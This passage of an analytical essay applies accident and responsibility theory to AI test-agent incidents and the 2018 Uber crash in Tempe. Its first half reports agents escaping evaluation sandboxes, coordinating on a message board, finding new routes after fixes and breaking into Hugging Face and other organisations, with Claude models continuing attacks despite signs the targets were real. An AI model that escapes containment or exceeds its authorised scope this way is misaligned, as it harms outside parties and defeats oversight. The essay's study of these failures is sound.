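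Tight coupling is the weakest part of the case for a system accident. At Three Mile Island, the operators made their worst mistake within five minutes. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in, and a little over two days between the start of the new board and the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server. It could have stopped the tests at any time. But this slack could help only if OpenAI used it. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until the 19th, eight days after the break-in began, so the agents were quick compared with the people watching them.

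Perrow's test is whether the designers could have anticipated the sequence. In May they probably could not have. By 7 July, agents had already set up a message board, reached the internet and taken over the package store, and different members of staff had seen each of these things. The next step, from the internet to somebody else's computers, was easy to foresee in a test of hacking. Agents in training had even used exposed Hugging Face logins in May, though the staff may not have known this at the time. The break-in therefore looks more like a component failure accident, in which several failures occurred in sequence and OpenAI had already seen most of that sequence.

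### Whether it was an epistemic accident

Downer's epistemic accidents happen because a well-founded engineering belief was false. OpenAI's engineers relied on at least two false beliefs, that the package store would not let agents out and that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. The first had some support, since even the company that made the software did not know about several of the flaws. The second may have been reasonable before May.

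The case has two other features that Downer would expect. The models were new, and the same trouble kept returning because the engineers corrected a flaw without correcting the belief. After the engineers rebuilt the store, the agents found another way to use it within about a day of testing.

By July, however, people at OpenAI had seen the agents exchanging messages, so the belief that the agents would work alone was no longer well founded. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An organisation can therefore hold a belief that some of its own members know to be false. This case is closer to the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's unheeded warning than to the Comet, whose makers had no such evidence before the first crash.

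The agents' belief about the grader fits Downer's idea better, except that no engineer held it. The agents had good evidence for it from their instructions and a published paper, but it was wrong. If OpenAI had told them truthfully how it would mark the tests, many might have submitted their flags and finished. That would have spared Hugging Face but produced false scores, so OpenAI would also have needed a better grader.

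### The accident of autonomous agents, and a wider one

Virilio would presumably have called the break-in the specific accident of autonomous agents, meaning an accident that can happen only because such agents exist. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or worked out how to break into it. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

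Whether the claim holds depends on how we describe the event, as it did with car crashes. Computer programs have caused unplanned intrusions before. In November 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, apparently far more than he had expected. But Morris wrote every method his program used, whereas the agents found their own. If we describe the accident as a break-in whose methods no person devised, it does seem to require something like an autonomous agent.

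Virilio's idea would not have helped OpenAI predict when an accident would happen. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, said that companies had run such tests for years but that the models' abilities had changed. It would be more useful for a company planning a test to ask whether its agents have become capable enough to leave the sandbox, and Virilio's idea does not help answer that.

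The incident is a poor example of an integral accident, which is one felt everywhere at once. The disclosed damage was limited, and most people heard about it from the news. But the incident did cross several boundaries. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents took over a program that a customer of another company, Modal, was running on Modal's service, and they stored stolen material on a third company's service. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never reached users. The case shows that a failure can spread through shared services, but not how far the next one might go.

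### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April.

These agents could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests had left the connection open. The agents had been told they had no internet access. They had to find a flag in an imaginary company's network, and they treated the real computers they reached as part of the exercise.

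| Claude model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the imaginary company's name | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

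Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a model can keep believing a false assurance despite contrary evidence. Early in the run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. It then took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. Anthropic thinks the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

This was fairly clearly a component failure accident. Two mistakes, an open connection and a false statement about it, led to harm in a way that anyone could have foreseen by asking what would happen if the connection was open. No agents cooperated, and no one had to discover an unknown flaw. Anthropic draws the same contrast with OpenAI's case and says its own was closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That claim is convenient for Anthropic, and the first row of the table is evidence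 against it, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and that did not make it stop.

In one respect, the smaller case better illustrates an accident that spreads. The package was available for about an hour, and one of the systems that ran it belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had no prior information about. The model then obtained that company's login details and used them to gain further access. The connected system also contained a remedy, because the public registry that carried the package removed it automatically.

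Anthropic found about one such run in every 23,500 it reviewed. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Without the break-in at Hugging Face, these accidents might never have been discovered, so a lack of publicly reported accidents at other AI companies would be weak evidence that their tests were safe.

### Whether the causes were ordinary and preventable

Critics of normal accident theory can argue that the Hugging Face case can be explained without it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Recorded Future blamed governance in a piece titled *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Kroll and colleagues, who were not writing about this incident, describe the same pattern in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured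 patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the early incidents.

Hindsight could be making the warnings look clearer than they were, but the staff investigated the alert of 27 June, connected it with the tests and the message board, and let the run continue. Pausing it would have meant losing some time and computing, a small loss compared with a break-in at another company.

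OpenAI has also shown that some simple measures might have helped. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software used in its commercial products. In the example of 4,400 agents with unsolved tasks, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of at least one attempt from about 99% to about 4%. Ten such rounds of testing would raise it to about 36%. The hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own, and it comes from tests designed after the company knew what to look for.

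OpenAI turned safeguards off because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to hack. However, it could have kept the monitoring and a quick way to stop the tests, neither of which would have changed the scores.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that this particular accident was inevitable, but it does less to weaken the broader argument about AI. Perrow always said that preventable accidents were far more common than system accidents, so he would expect another preventable one. But until someone finds an AI accident that competent people could not have anticipated from the warnings they had, his theory remains a forecast about AI rather than an explanation of the accidents that have already happened.

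### Parts that have goals

Unlike the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, the agents at OpenAI were searching for a way past the rules of the test. Theories of accidental interaction may therefore be the wrong tool for explaining what they did.

Backups protect less well against an agent searching for weaknesses than against random failures. Suppose three barriers each fail at random on one day in 1,000. The chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a billion. A searching agent can find a weakness in each barrier one at a time, so the failures don't have to coincide. If each barrier has an even chance of containing a weakness the agent can find, the agent will get through one time in eight. Using the first calculation here would underestimate the risk by a factor of 125 million.

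The risk is greater when agents share discoveries, because only one has to succeed for the others to benefit. One agent found the Hugging Face logins and posted them, and hundreds could then build on its work. In a reactor, leaks do not spread from one pipe to another through shared information.

The rebuilt package store was a rough test of whether the messages and internet access were part of a plan. OpenAI closed the old routes, and the agents found new ones within about a day of testing, as one would expect from a system pursuing an aim rather than from a random fault. Habit may partly explain this, since OpenAI had trained the main model while the earlier board existed and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. Even so, a habit of looking for another route is more dangerous than a fault that stops once someone repairs it.

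However, the systems that accident theorists study have always included people with goals. Perrow's plants included operators and managers, and Sagan wrote about departments that protected their own interests. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its peers were doing it and it should continue. Vaughan described something similar at NASA, where people judged each new risk by what they had already accepted. Haldar's title calls the case a systems problem more than an alignment problem (a problem with the models' aims). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company blamed alignment and security equally.

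The agents were also far from united. They overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes impersonated each other by mistake. One declined to join the attack because it was malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and obeyed when a third vetoed the idea as manipulation. Perrow's theory is designed to take such interactions into account, while a theory that treated the agents as one attacker with a single goal would miss them.

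Leveson's approach works best here, because she asks who should enforce each safety rule rather than how often each part breaks. The rule in this case was that agents under test must not affect computers outside the test. The network, the package store and the staff were all supposed to enforce it, and none of them did. But her examples mostly concern things that do not try to get around safety rules. To apply her approach to agents, engineers would also have to assume, as bank vault designers do, that something will look for any safeguard they have left out.

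High reliability research suggests encouraging AI agents to report problems, a remedy that would make no sense for a mechanical part such as a valve. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report what they had found. OpenAI could give agents an easy way to report problems and reward them for using it.

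OpenAI could also give agents a way to stop by giving them credit for saying when a task is impossible. This would remove much of the reason to cheat on the tasks that dominated the message board. OpenAI would then have to make sure that agents did not call a task impossible just because it was hard. For the 198 tasks that no model has solved, it would first have to find out which ones have a solution.

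## Who is responsible for a harm nobody intended

Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face, but people can deserve blame for a harm they did not intend, like a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. Philosophers have therefore asked what blame requires, if not intention, and whether a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

### The usual conditions of blame

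Blaming someone for a harm usually requires that they contributed to it, had enough control to act differently, and knew, or could reasonably have found out, what might happen.

Suppose a patient dies after a nurse sets up a drug pump. If the patient died of an unrelated heart attack, the nurse did not contribute to the death. If the pump delivered ten times the dose she had set, she had no control over the dose. If the pharmacy put the wrong drug in a bottle labelled as the right one, she didn't know what she was giving and had no reasonable way to find out.

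These excuses have limits. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he had control when he decided to drink. Ignorance does not excuse someone if the harm was foreseeable.

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Someone who is not at fault may still owe an explanation or money. In many countries, the owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the damage it does, even if he locked the cage properly.

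### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Companies have the same problem. The people whose separate decisions led to the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster could each say that their own decision would have been harmless by itself.

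Thompson preferred to judge each official by his or her own contribution. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats those who objected the same as those who didn't. He also distrusted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, since a clerk who stamps an unjust order is not innocent just because another clerk would have stamped it.

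Thompson's method works well when at least one contribution was faulty in itself. If every contribution was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame under it. Even then, we can ask whether it was anyone's job to consider how the decisions would combine and, if not, who decided that.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines create a different problem. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control and responsibility to the operator by explaining in a manual what to expect. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe everything it will do.

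One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its maker could not have predicted it. He adds that some machines learn by trial and error while people are using them. Their errors are part of how they learn, and are not evidence that a programmer made a mistake.

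Matthias concludes that society must either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. Such harms already occur. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost. Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases more common.

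*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) focuses on harms that nobody foresaw, where the knowledge condition is most likely to fail. But a harm can be unforeseen in its details and still be foreseeable in kind. The lift's maker could predict that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody, even though it could not predict that particular wait. A fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have limited the harm. There is a real responsibility gap only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen or limited even the kind of harm that occurred.

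### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which he or she had limited control. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the automated system rather than the person.

Her examples include Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their instruments had misled them, and the plant's managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks.

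Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed more than their control over the plant justified. To decide whether somebody is in a moral crumple zone, we therefore have to find out how much control they really had.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez.

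| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
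| 1.2 | Sees a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control of the car to Vasquez | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph as she walked across the road. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not predict her path.

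Two braking functions might have helped. Uber's software waited a second before braking hard, because its engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. After that delay, it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

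Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when a British research centre recreated the crash on a test track, using a dummy with a bicycle, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

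Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

Several months earlier, Uber had switched from two operators in each car to one, which let it test more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber's testing division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. It filmed its operators, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

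In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fox News reported her lawyers' claim that she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show was playing. If so, her employer's software helped distract her. But she had told investigators that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the car's tablet, whose records showed no activity. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial resolved the dispute.

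### How well each idea fits the crash

The problem of many hands fits the company's side of the Tempe crash very well.

| What Uber did | Reason given | Who had to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Released software that did not expect people to cross away from a crossing | It was still under development | The operator |
| Suppressed hard braking for a second | To avoid false alarms | The operator |
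| Switched off Volvo's braking | Technical conflicts | Uber's software and the operator |
| Removed the second operator | More cars on the road, and a tablet that made note-taking easier | The remaining operator |
| Seldom checked the recordings | None reported | Operators, who could report themselves or one another |

Each decision had some justification, but all of them relied on one person staying alert at night on a route she had completed 73 times. Uber had evidence that this was unwise. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it rarely checked whether operators were following its rule against using phones, but it still caught 18 of them breaking it.

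By Thompson's standard, the managers who removed the second operator and neglected the recordings have the weakest excuses. The engineer who suppressed the brakes has a better excuse if they were told to expect two alert people in the car. Herzberg also contributed to the crash by crossing where she did, probably while impaired by methamphetamine. But Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing in this way, so it can't claim it had no reason to expect her.

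Matthias's responsibility gap hardly applies to this crash. Engineers may not have been able to predict how the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle in the dark, but they knew that it sometimes misclassified things, and they had designed how it would respond when a classification changed and in an emergency. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

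Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could see through the windscreen and could have stopped the car. She also chose to stream a television show. But the NTSB points to research showing that people are very bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and become worse at it as the machine improves. Uber gave her a job that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and did not check on her. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person convicted of a crime.

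The NTSB identifies a "probable cause" so that engineers and managers know what to prevent. Its finding that her inattention was the probable cause is not a verdict. The board says it does not assign fault, and American law does not allow its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Many newspaper readers will still take the finding to mean that she was the one to blame.

### Whether choosing to use the machine closes the gap

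Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists, because using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A man who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted which child it would bite.

Matthias anticipates this reply. He grants that a lift maker might be responsible for selling a dangerous type of lift without a proper warning, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what one lift did. He also says that there might have been no safer system to choose. The distinction is correct, but it matters less than he suggests. We usually blame the dog's owner for releasing the dog, and that is enough to make the owner answerable for the bite.

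The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2025) goes further, arguing in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that many people are usually responsible for a harm that AI causes, and that the hard part is dealing with so many of them in practice. The Tempe crash supports his view, since several people had done something wrong.

The reply works less well when using the machine was the right choice. Suppose self-driving cars reduce a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 20, and the makers have tested them thoroughly and fixed every fault they could find. Some of the 20 may be people whom a human driver would not have hit. Nobody did wrong by putting the cars on the road, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for those deaths. This leaves a gap in blame, though a smaller one than Matthias describes. The makers could still pay the families whether or not anyone was at fault, as the owner of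 the tiger must.

### Responsibility for AI agents

AI agents make it easier for the person who started a task to say that somebody else carried it out. Air Canada made a similar argument about a much simpler program, a chatbot that had wrongly told a grieving passenger he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

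Under long-standing law, an employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, and so has a reason to choose, reward and supervise employees carefully. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which act very quickly and make decisions that people may be unable to interpret. An AI agent also has no savings to lose and does not fear prison. These are good reasons to keep responsibility with the people and companies that use agents, rather than conclude that nobody is responsible.

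It is harder to decide which of those people should be responsible. Suppose a programmer must approve each command before an AI agent runs it on her company's computers. After approving 300 harmless commands, she will probably approve the next without reading it. If that command deletes the customer records, the log will show that she agreed. She would then be in a moral crumple zone much like Vasquez's, except that she might have been trying to do her job. If the company wants her to consider each request, it should ask for her approval rarely, explain what the command could damage, and give her time to refuse.

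When hundreds of AI agents act together, as they did at Hugging Face, many of the contributors to a harm are not human. This makes it harder to find out what happened, but it leaves fewer people to consider. The agents cannot be blamed in the way a colleague can, so we have to ask whether the people who started them, trained them or could have stopped them are responsible.

### Looking forward with Jonas

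Vermaas and colleagues ask how engineers should cope when they cannot foresee what a design will do. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave one answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought modern technology had become so powerful that blaming people after a harm was no longer enough. His model was a parent, who is responsible for a baby because the baby is vulnerable and in the parent's care, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

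Jonas also argued that when the stakes are high enough and forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the worse forecast, because nobody has the right to gamble with the future of humanity. Under this rule, people can't excuse a harm by saying they didn't know it would happen, because their ignorance was a reason to be cautious.

The usual objection to Jonas's rule is that every option may have a terrible forecast. Someone who fears a reactor accident will reject nuclear power, while someone who fears climate change may demand more of it. The rule does not settle which fear should count for more. It is more useful when only one option has such a forecast and caution requires giving up little.

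The rule was meant for threats to humankind, but a modest version of it suits Uber's decision. Managers could have predicted either that a lone operator would stay alert or that she would not. Planning for the worse case would have meant paying a second operator in each car. A forward-looking duty like this leaves room for blame, because we can blame people for neglecting it. If managers had a duty to plan for an inattentive operator and failed to, they can't say afterwards that only she was at fault.

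### Tragedy and regret without fault

Some harms happen even when everybody has been careful. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver not to blame himself, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. He might want to visit the parents or help them, even though he did nothing wrong.

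The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2012) applied the idea of tragedy to engineering, using the example of the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers often lack full control and knowledge, and their duties can conflict. He thought that people who judge engineers should listen to their experience and be less harsh, but he denied that this let individuals or companies escape responsibility. The legal outcome partly fits his view. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against two of its rig supervisors.

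In *Tragedies of Technology*, Grossarth and Grunwald (2026) set two conditions for calling a technology's consequences tragic. People must have expected the technology to improve human life in some fundamental way, and they must experience at least a partial reversal of that promise. A roof tile that falls and kills a passer-by is a misfortune rather than a tragedy, because nobody promised that roof tiles would end fatal accidents. The reversal can be direct or a gradual loss, such as having less freedom to shape one's own life.

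Grossarth and Grunwald's main example is the Germanwings crash of 2015. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from outside. A Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The door's part in the crash was an unintended consequence of a safety measure. Grossarth and Grunwald complain that the public debate was mostly about who was responsible and hardly touched on the tragic side of the story.

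That debate was worth having, because people who had accepted the disaster as a tragic consequence of safer doors might not have looked for a rule to prevent another one. American airlines already kept two people in the cockpit at all times, and European regulators recommended the same rule within days of the crash.

The two conditions also do not separate blameless harms from culpable ones. Supporters of self-driving cars promised that the cars would save lives, and one of the cars killed Herzberg, so her death meets both conditions. But it still resulted from careless decisions. Calling her death tragic describes how people experience it and leaves open who was at fault.

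### Whether "accident" and "tragedy" excuse the powerful

A company whose product has killed someone has good reason to call the death an "accident" or a "tragedy". "Accident" suggests that nobody could have prevented it, and "tragedy" invites sympathy for everyone involved, including the company. Grossarth and Grunwald notice part of this problem in how people say that robots are taking their jobs, when they could say that managers have decided to replace them with robots.

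The Tempe crash shows how easily a harm can look unavoidable. In the car's dashcam video, Herzberg appears out of the dark about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

It is also hard to call the harm unavoidable when the people responsible could remove several of its causes within nine months. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, stopped suppressing its own brakes and put a second person back in each car. Still, hindsight makes such changes look more obvious than they were, and a company should not be punished for improving its cars.

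We can still call such harms accidents, because the word describes only what people intended. "Tragedy" needs more care, because people often take it to mean that nobody was at fault. Before a company calls a harm a tragedy, it should have to show that the harm came from an unavoidable error and not a culpable one.

Blame can also protect the powerful. After the Tempe crash, the conviction of one operator may have helped Uber's reputation more than calling the crash a tragedy, because it gave the public someone to hold responsible who no longer worked there. An independent body that could examine the car, the recordings and the company's decisions, and publish what it found, protected the public better than the conviction did.
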